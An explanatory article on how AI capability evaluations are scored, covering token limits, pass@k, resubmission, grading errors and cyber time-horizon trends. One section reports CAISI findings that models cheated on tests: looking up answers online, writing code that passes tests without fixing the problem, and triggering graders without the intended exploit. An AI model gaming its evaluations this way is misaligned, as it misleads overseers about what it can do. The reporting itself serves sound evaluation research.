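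Models also make gains on much larger software projects when limits are far higher. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. According to AISI, it made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. The METR staff suggest that extra tokens are useful for large projects that can be divided into parts, and for experiments that benefit from trying many options that each take few resources. They add that METR does not yet know where the limits are.

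### Where additional tokens help

McFadyen and colleagues think that the subject of a test matters less than whether the model can do something useful with a long attempt, such as searching for alternatives, using tools, or revising and checking its answer. On a security puzzle, a model can try an idea, see that it failed and try another. It has no such way to test its answer to a question about a patient, so after a few thousand tokens it can only reword or second-guess what it has written.

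Humanity's Last Exam offers some support for this explanation. Models take the exam without tools, so they can't test an answer by running a program. They gained 15.5 points past the usual limit when the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, compared with 8.3 points without this feedback. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where models can run code, the gain was almost the same in both conditions, as would be expected if the models could already check much of their work themselves. But a model that learns its answer is wrong can also keep guessing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking.

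Several results fit less well:

- Models can run programs on SWE-Bench Pro too, yet they gained almost nothing past 16 million tokens.
- They gained 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam with neither tools nor any word on whether they were right.
- On HealthBench they gained only half a point even when the scaffold reported the score of each answer.

The researchers offer other possible reasons for the HealthBench result. The models may lack the necessary medical knowledge, the grading model may not detect further improvements, or the scaffold may be poorly suited to this kind of task. The high starting point probably explains part of the SWE-Bench Pro result, since a model that can find a solution by checking its work will usually have found it before 16 million tokens. Large gains may depend on a model being able to check its work, but this ability does not guarantee them at every limit.

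### How newer models gain more from the same tokens

Newer models mostly reach higher success rates than older ones when both have plenty of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes.
- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
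- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

For each benchmark, they fitted a statistical model that relates these quantities to an AI model's release date and accounts for task difficulty. They scaled release dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so each figure below is the estimated difference between those two models on a task of average difficulty. The token results are converted from logarithms into percentages. The Last Ones is missing because it is a single task.

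| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | 49% fewer |

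Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. The researchers conclude that progress has come mainly from reach and reliability. That is a reasonable summary across the benchmarks, but it understates the efficiency gain in cybersecurity, where the newest model, Mythos Preview, needed only about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, OpenAI's o3, on tasks that it could solve. Mythos Preview came out only a year after o3. The FrontierMath estimates again depend on just 12 problems.

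When a model becomes more efficient, its success rate rises even under a tight token limit, because it finishes sooner. Gains in reach, meaning the ability to solve tasks that models previously could not, are easier to miss under such a limit. On the cyber tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, these gains were largest on the harder tasks, which tend to need the most tokens. A tester who keeps the limit low will therefore record much of the improvement on tasks that models could already solve, but less of the improvement on newly solvable tasks.

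On every benchmark, newer models tended to start succeeding after fewer tokens. On the cyber tasks, their success rates also climbed faster from that point. Ranking the ten models by how fast their success rates climbed gives almost the same order as ranking them by release date, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. This pattern was weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, with a correlation of 0.6, and nearly absent on the other three benchmarks.

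These averages include many tasks on which newer models did worse than their predecessors. AISI reports that these made up roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

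## What counts as a success?

Testers can score the same ten attempts as 30%, 69% or 97%, depending on whether they report the share of attempts finished, the share of steps completed or the chance of at least one success. Letting models submit more than one answer per attempt also raised scores on five public benchmarks by 6 to 17 percentage points.

### Four figures from ten attempts

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step range. The model finished the range in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

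| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate (also called pass@1) | 3 / 10 = 30% | How often does a single attempt finish the whole attack? |
| Steps completed | 22 / 32 = 69% | How far does an attempt get on average? |
| Solved at least once | Yes | Has the model ever finished? |
| Pass@10, if attempts are independent | 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% | How likely is at least one success in ten new attempts? |

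The average success rate counts only runs that complete the last step. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that evaluation, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so its success rate was 0%, the same as that of a model that never got past the first step.

Counting steps separates such models, but it treats every step as equally hard and important. An attacker who wants the data at the end of the chain gains little from an attempt that stalls at step 22. The average also doesn't show how much the attempts varied. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

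"Solved at least once" shows that a model can do a task, but it doesn't measure how often the model succeeds, and a tester who runs more attempts is more likely to see a success. It also can't register further progress on a task after the first success. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts. That doubled the average success rate but left "solved at least once" unchanged.

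Some testers require more than one success, as McFadyen and colleagues do with their two-success rule for reach. The stricter rule makes a large difference when there are few attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, five attempts will produce at least one success 83% of the time, but at least two only 47% of the time.

### Pass@k and independent attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure suits cases where an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The 97% figure for Mythos Preview assumes that each attempt has a 30% chance of success, regardless of the results of the others.

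Ten attempts are too few to establish that chance. If it were really 10%, pass@10 would be 65%. Attempts can also fail for a shared reason, such as a fault in the range or in one of the model's tools. An attacker would also face a different network, which might contain an obstacle that the model can't pass however many times it tries.

Failed attempts also had no consequences in this test. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. On a defended network, the first failure might alert someone who then blocks the other nine attempts. The 97% therefore applies to ten fresh starts on an undefended copy of the same range.

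The calculation can be far off when tasks differ in difficulty. In an early joint test, the UK's AISI and CAISI, then called US AISI, gave an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten attempts at each of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench, a public benchmark (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Overall, 26.5% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, pass@10 would have been about 95%. In fact, the model solved only 13 tasks at least once, for a pass@10 of 32.5%. It solved eight tasks every time, five some of the time and 27 never, so repeated attempts could help only with the five.

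Testers therefore calculate pass@k for each task separately and then average across tasks. If a model made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. For Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, with n = 10 and c = 3, the formula gives 30% for pass@1, 53% for pass@2, 92% for pass@5 and 100% for pass@10. The last figure differs from the 97% above because the formula uses only the attempts that took place, and the only possible group of ten includes the three successes.

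When k equals the number of attempts, as it often does in government tests, pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once. One lucky attempt can move a task's score from 0% to 100%. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* (2025) found that with few attempts at mathematics competition problems, pass@k ranked models less stably than the average success rate did. It also warned that an "any success" rule does not suit tasks with graded answers.

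### The measures in the 2024 joint reports

The two bodies published a second joint report a month later, on OpenAI's o1. In both reports, they used pass@10 as the main measure for cyber tasks and other measures for other tasks. They chose pass@10 because a user can often check quickly whether an agent has succeeded, and so can repeat the request until it works.

| Test | Tester | Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
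|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | US | Pass@10 | 32.5% | 45% |
| Cybench | US | Pass@1 | 26.5% | 34.5% |
| Capture-the-flag tasks, easiest level | UK | Pass@10 | 90% | 79% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | Pass@1 | 66% | 50% |
| MLAgentBench (improving machine learning models) | US | Average score, from 0% for a simple baseline to 100% for the best human result | 57% | 48% |

Each column comes from that model's own report. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) retested the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the o1 report, it scored 35% on Cybench by pass@10, one task more than before, and 29.8% by pass@1.

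The choice of measure could change which model came first. In the Sonnet report, the new Claude model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on Cybench by pass@1 (26.5% to 25.8%) but lost by pass@10 (32.5% to 35%). Both gaps were well within the margin of error, so the result was best read as a tie, though a tester who published only one measure could have named a winner.

A larger difference could also disappear under pass@10. On three UK tasks that involved working inside an operating system, o1 and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a pass@10 of 60%. But o1's pass@1 was also 60%, while the older model's was 13%, so o1 was far more dependable for anyone who needed the job done on the first try. The 60% for pass@10 must be approximate, since a share of three tasks has to be a multiple of a third. The o1 report also gives two different figures for o1's pass@10 on the UK's second-easiest level,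 46% in its summary and 36% in its results section.

The testers also combined attempts in two other ways. For MLAgentBench, the US tester also reported the best score from five attempts, and later from ten. This is the equivalent of pass@k for tasks with a continuous score, and it likewise assumes that someone can tell which attempt was best. Choosing the best attempt by its test score biases the result upwards, though the testers thought the bias was small. For a set of 33 biology questions, the tester asked o1 each question 20 times and marked only its most frequent answer. On that measure, o1 matched human experts. Users who cannot check an answer themselves can still take the most frequent one, whereas pass@20 would have credited o1 with any question it got right even once.

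Some tasks also needed a pass mark. In the Sonnet report, the UK tester gave partial credit on a few software and machine learning tasks and counted a score above 80% as a success. A different pass mark would have changed the success rate even if the model's work stayed the same.

By April 2026, AISI was reporting average success rates for its capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview's 73% on expert-level tasks is the share of attempts that succeeded, which is a stricter measure than the pass@10 figures of 2024. Official guidance has not settled on a single measure. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduced draft guidance for public comment, said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, excluded tests of agents from the scope of its best-practice document.

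### Second answers and feedback

A tester has to decide whether the model's first answer in an attempt is final. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 did not give the number of answers allowed per attempt, and the other 33 allowed one.

In their own tests, the researchers allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try a substantially different approach. In half of the attempts, it also told the model whether the answer was right. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

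| Benchmark | Average gain from resubmission (points) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

These gains compare the first answer with the best result the model reached later in the same attempt. They could not be negative, because a later mistake never cancelled an earlier correct answer. HealthBench normally gives a score rather than a pass or fail, so for this comparison the researchers set a pass mark of 0.38, the median.

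On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, models made 90% of their gain from resubmission within three or four answers. To reach the same share, they needed 12 or 13 answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and on TerminalBench they needed five with feedback and 14 without. Two or three answers to a health question use few tokens, which probably explains why resubmission helped on HealthBench while higher token limits did not.

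Feedback made a clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and, to a lesser extent, SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, the success rate rose from about 24% on the first answer to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. Feedback did not reduce the number of tries models needed to find the right answer. On the exam, models that eventually succeeded used slightly more tries with feedback than without, which suggests that being told they were wrong led them to keep trying. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions, which a model could have answered by trying each option.

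McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. Cyber tasks often have such a check, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. In the 2024 joint tests, the agent could also continue until it found a correct solution on certain tasks where a user could easily have checked its work. But someone who asks a model an exam-style question usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell the model that it is wrong. Few users could therefore obtain the 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, though it is useful for studying how models search.

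Even the 33% depends on generous scoring. Without feedback, the model submits several answers, and the researchers count a success if any of them is right, whereas a user would have to pick one. When the researchers credited only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a working fix kept it. This last result must refer to crediting the last answer, since crediting only the first would remove the whole gain from resubmission. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

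### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens for a task can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten. A single long attempt can build on its earlier work, while short attempts each start afresh, which helps if the model tends to stick with a bad early approach.

McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their existing attempts to compare pass@1 for one attempt at the full token limit with pass@10 for ten attempts at a tenth of the limit each. The figures are averages across six models.

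| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Difference (points) | Total tokens above which ten attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23–30 million |

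Ten short attempts did much better than one long attempt on the two question-answering benchmarks, where a model needs only the question to begin. On the other three, the model works in a computing environment and has to explore it again in every attempt. When the token total is small, a tenth of it is too little to make progress, and short attempts overtook the long one only near the top of the range the researchers tested. On FrontierMath, the difference is a third of a problem.

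The newest models gained least from splitting the tokens across several attempts. On FrontierMath, the three most recent of the six models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. These models seem better at recovering from a bad start, so restarting helps them less.

The large gains on question-answering probably overstate the case for short attempts, for several reasons:

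- The long attempts rarely used all their tokens. On both benchmarks, most of those that did not succeed ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, so the ten short attempts probably used more tokens in practice.
- Pass@10 again assumes that someone can recognise the one good answer among ten, which is hardest on exactly these two benchmarks.
- The model that graded HealthBench was erratic. It overrated 17% of the answers in a check by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and underrated about as many. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out on average. But a rule that credits the best of ten answers favours those that the grader overrated, so the errors need not cancel under pass@10.

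Splitting the tokens across several attempts could greatly reduce the chance of completing a long cyberattack. Mythos Preview had a 30% success rate on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens per attempt. Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, since no model has finished that range in AISI's tests with a limit below 30 million.

### Successes and failures recorded in error

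An automatic grader can record a success even when the model has not done what the task was meant to test. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported how often this happened in CAISI's tests. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. CAISI used a language model to search the transcripts of its past tests, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating.

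| Benchmark | How the model cheated | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a worked solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Produced the effect that the grader checks for without using the intended software flaw | 4.8% |

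These are shares of all attempts, including failures, so cheating made up a larger share of the successes. If 30% of attempts on CVE-Bench had succeeded, for example, the 4.8% of attempts that involved cheating would have made up 16% of the successes. The figures are also lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

An average across models can hide a problem with one of them. According to CAISI, all five cases of code written just to pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini. They made up 1% of its 498 attempts, five times the average. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 found answers online, and GPT-5 did so more often. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing tried it on at least one Cybench task, and none of the guesses was right.

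Even rare cheating can affect pass@10 scores, because a single dishonest success in ten attempts marks a task as solved. On CVE-Bench, which had only 15 tasks in this analysis, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. More attempts would have made them more likely to find each loophole.

Graders also record some failures by mistake. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tools, neither of which shows that a model could not do the task. In the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AISI staff counted answers as correct when the agent had obtained the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. The US tester was stricter with o1 on questions about DNA sequences, and marked an answer of 380 wrong because the key gave 379.

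When a language model grades the answers, its mistakes may be mostly in one direction. McFadyen and colleagues checked their grader for Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models. The grader had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones (12%), so the reported success rates on that exam are probably somewhat too low.

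## How do the token limit and the success threshold change time horizons and growth trends?

A model's time horizon is usually several times longer at a 50% success threshold than at 80%, and raising the token limit can also make it several times longer. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the 80% horizon is about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. The token limit also has a large effect on how fast horizons appear to grow, while the threshold has little effect. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

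### How AISI estimates a time horizon

A time horizon measures how long tasks take a skilled human, not how long the model works on them. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

AISI estimates the horizon in four steps:

1. It gives each capture-the-flag task a human time. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task is 12 hours.
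2. It runs the model on every task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% for short tasks towards 0% for long ones.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The usual form of the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ),

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. Setting p(t) to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

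H₈₀ = H / 4^(1/k).

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a prediction for tasks like those in AISI's suite, run with the same scaffold and token limit. To show the uncertainty, AISI redraws the tasks and attempts at random 1,000 times and recalculates the horizon each time.

### How far apart the 50% and 80% horizons lie

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes when the model came out in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted on the forum LessWrong by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio between them is about 5.5, which makes k about 0.8. The formula then gives the rest of the curve:

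| Chance of success | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 30 seconds |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 66% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 26% | 8 hours |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A model with a 50% horizon of about two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% therefore reflects which tasks are in the suite, and running a failed task again would often not help.

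Two testers can report very different horizons for models of similar ability if they use different success thresholds. Lyptus Research, which is not a government body, estimated a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex on cyber tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If this model's 50% horizon were 5.5 times its 80% horizon, as GPT-5's was, its 80% horizon would be about 34 minutes. AISI, using its own tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, reports an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes for an unnamed recent frontier model.

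The threshold matters much less for growth. If k is the same for every model, the two horizons differ by the same factor, so they double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every 8 months at both thresholds. Comparing just two models is less reliable. Between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, METR's 50% horizon rose by 49% (from 1 hour 32 minutes), but its 80% horizon rose by only 25% (from 20 minutes).

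### How a token limit shortens the horizon

AISI calculates the horizon at a given token limit from the model's success rates at that point on its success curves. A low limit shortens the horizon because most of the successes it removes are on longer tasks. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Human time | Success with ample tokens | Share of those successes that come within the limit | Measured success |
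|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| 12 hours | 65% | 30% | About 20% |

The limit cuts this model's 80% horizon from 4 hours to 1 hour, and its 50% horizon from more than 12 hours to just under 4. With ample tokens, the model would still succeed 65% of the time on the longest tasks, so the tester could only extrapolate its 50% horizon. A low limit therefore makes the horizon easier to measure, but the result understates what the model can do.

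### How many tokens a longer task needs

AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve each task. The data cover 78 of its own cyber tasks, with 11 models, and 211 of METR's software tasks, with 20 models. In both sets, the relation was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α,

with α between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If α is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. In July 2026, AISI described the paper behind this estimate as forthcoming.

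AISI's rule of thumb (thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's, billions for a week's) appears in the same footnote as the exponent but implies a much steeper relation. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by 60 and tokens by about 1,000, for an exponent of

α = log(1,000) / log(60) ≈ 1.7.

The exponent is about 1.9 for work lasting between an hour and a 40-hour week. The next table assumes that an hour's work uses 2 million tokens, and the other two token counts are calculated from the fitted exponents.

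| | A minute | An hour | A 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | Thousands | Millions | Billions |
| α = 1.0 | 33,000 | 2 million | 80 million |
| α = 0.7 | About 114,000 | 2 million | About 26 million |

For its cyber tasks, AISI's own results rule out a generous reading that would make the two agree. In that reading, a minute's work takes about 420,000 tokens, and an exponent of 1.0 puts an hour's at 25 million and a week's at 1 billion. But Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens, so even "millions" for an hour's work looks too high for that model.

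The fitted exponent deserves more weight than the rule, at least for tasks of the lengths that AISI and METR have tested. However, the plot can include only tasks that some model has solved, so long tasks that need more tokens than the testers allowed are missing. This would make the relation look flatter than it is. More models solve the short tasks, so there are more chances for one to succeed with unusually few tokens, which may make the relation look steeper than it is.

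The relation might also become steeper for very long work, because rereading makes an agent's total tokens grow faster than its number of turns. The model that used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode provides some evidence for the billions in AISI's rule, but MirrorCode is only one benchmark and covers one kind of work.

### How much higher limits lengthen horizons

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the unnamed model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. Lyptus found a similar effect at the 50% threshold, where GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its limit increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

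| Test | Increase in tokens | Increase in horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model (80%) | 20-fold | 6-fold |
| AISI, frontier (80%) | 20-fold | 7-fold |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex (50%) | 5-fold | 3.4-fold |

In each case, the horizon grew by a smaller factor than the limit. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, exponents of 0.7 to 1.0 would imply that 20 times as many tokens lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold. The smaller gains suggest that models also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens do not fix. The exponent is also based on the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, whereas an 80% horizon requires the model to succeed most of the time, which probably takes more tokens.

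Raising the token limit changes the slope of the growth trend because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. If it multiplied every model's time horizon by the same factor, the whole line would move up and its slope would stay the same.

To see how this could produce a trend 60% steeper, take AISI's two estimates for the frontier and suppose that the best model of a year earlier had a horizon of 15 minutes at the low limit and 30 minutes at the high one. (These two figures are invented to match AISI's result.)

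| Limit | Best model a year earlier | Frontier | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 8-fold, or 3 doublings | 4 months |
| 50 million | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 28-fold, or 4.8 doublings | 2.5 months |

The high limit gives 4.8 doublings a year instead of 3, so the trend is 60% steeper. In this example, someone who saw only the results at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate the older model's horizon by a factor of two and the newer model's by a factor of seven.

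### Why published doubling times differ

AISI calculates doubling times by plotting the horizons of only the most capable models at each point in time against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for models released since late 2024 and tested with 2.5 million tokens.

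The start date alone can account for a difference of this size. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of software tasks and estimated doubling times of 196 days for models from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. All three periods end with the same models, so those that start later give more weight to the recent, faster growth. AISI doesn't say which period its 8-month figure covered, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop to 4.7 months came from new models and how much from a later start date.

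More recently, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) estimated that 50% time horizons, on tasks that are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Threshold | First models included | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | Not stated | 8 |
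| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 2019 | 6.5 |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 2024 | 2.9 |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data | Mostly software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | Not stated | 3.6 |

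The choice of models also affects the estimated trend, because only a few are at the frontier in any period. When AISI left out one model at a time, its 4.7-month estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The estimate also predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both well above the trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened AISI's 4.2-month figure slightly, to 4 months.

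The choice of tasks also affects the growth trend. For models released since 2023, time horizons doubled every 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and every 131 days on the new set. On the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The trend became steeper because the estimates fell for the earlier models and rose for the later one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

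None of the doubling times in the table comes from AISI's 50-million-token results. If a trend that doubles every 4.7 months were 60% steeper, it would double about every 2.9 months. This is only a rough guide, because AISI fitted the 60% comparison to the most recent year of models and the 4.7 months to a longer and earlier period.

### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon depends on the times that testers assign to their tasks. METR normally uses the geometric mean of successful human attempts, so a task that took one expert one hour and another four hours would be assigned two hours. METR thinks these times are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in an ordinary job, because its test-takers start each task without any background. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has only a few for its six tasks of that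 length.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these errors matter. If the human times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, METR's horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

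Doubling times are more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same amount. Doubling times change only if the error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger experts.

A more basic problem is that METR's method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Elsewhere, difficulty rose much as METR's method assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold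 increases.

The flat stretch matters for the choice of threshold because a model's 80% horizon can fall within it while its 50% horizon lies well beyond it. For example, GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes and its 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. Within the flat stretch, a small improvement in success could greatly lengthen the 80% horizon. AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 would also fall there if cyber tasks follow this pattern, but Fithian's software data can't confirm that they do.

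### When the tasks become too easy

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, a tester needs tasks that the model often fails, and AISI is running out of them. With the 2.5 million token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the limit. AISI could therefore put only a very loose upper bound on either model's time horizon.

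The frontier estimate of about 2 hours at this limit seems low compared with those results. One possible reason is that the models fail on some shorter tasks, which pulls the fitted curve down. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. The 2 hours may also be a point on the fitted trend rather than the newest model's horizon.

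AISI keeps the low token limit so that results stay comparable and time horizons stay measurable. If a model passes nearly every task, many different curves fit its results almost equally well, and they cross 80% success at very different task lengths.

Even so, AISI later published horizons at 50 million tokens. It used a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from taking an extreme shape when the data only weakly constrain it. The resulting estimate for frontier models, 14 hours, is longer than AISI's longest task, so it is an extrapolation and may depend partly on the penalty. It is good evidence that the horizon at 50 million tokens is much longer than 2 hours, but weaker evidence that it is 14 hours rather than 10 or 25.

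Comparability is the better of the two reasons. A horizon at 2.5 million tokens is a meaningful measure of what a model can do on a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low limits show what people with few resources could do with a model, while results at high limits show what well-funded groups could achieve. A long series of results at one low limit is useful for tracking low-budget capability, as long as readers do not take it as a measure of what well-funded groups could achieve.

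The other reason for the limit, that it keeps horizons measurable, is harder to justify in the long term. The limit makes models fail tasks that they could finish with more tokens, so the result depends increasingly on how efficiently a model uses tokens. Mythos Preview also had a perfect success rate on the longest tasks, so the limit no longer produces enough failures. AISI needs longer tasks with reliable human completion times. It says it is developing tougher tests, including new cyber ranges, but when it published its trend it had only two ranges, too few to use for time horizons.

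Another option is to fix task length and report how often models succeed. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI states that models complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Such a figure needs no extrapolation, but it will stop showing progress once success nears 100%.

### How METR handles the limit

METR runs each model six times on each task and tries to set a token limit high enough that it hardly affects the result. Its limits have differed between models. AISI's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete within 2.5 million tokens, while METR's is closer to a measure of how long a task the model can complete at all. METR's figures are therefore less likely to understate what the newest models can do, but they don't show how much models improve when the number of tokens is held constant.

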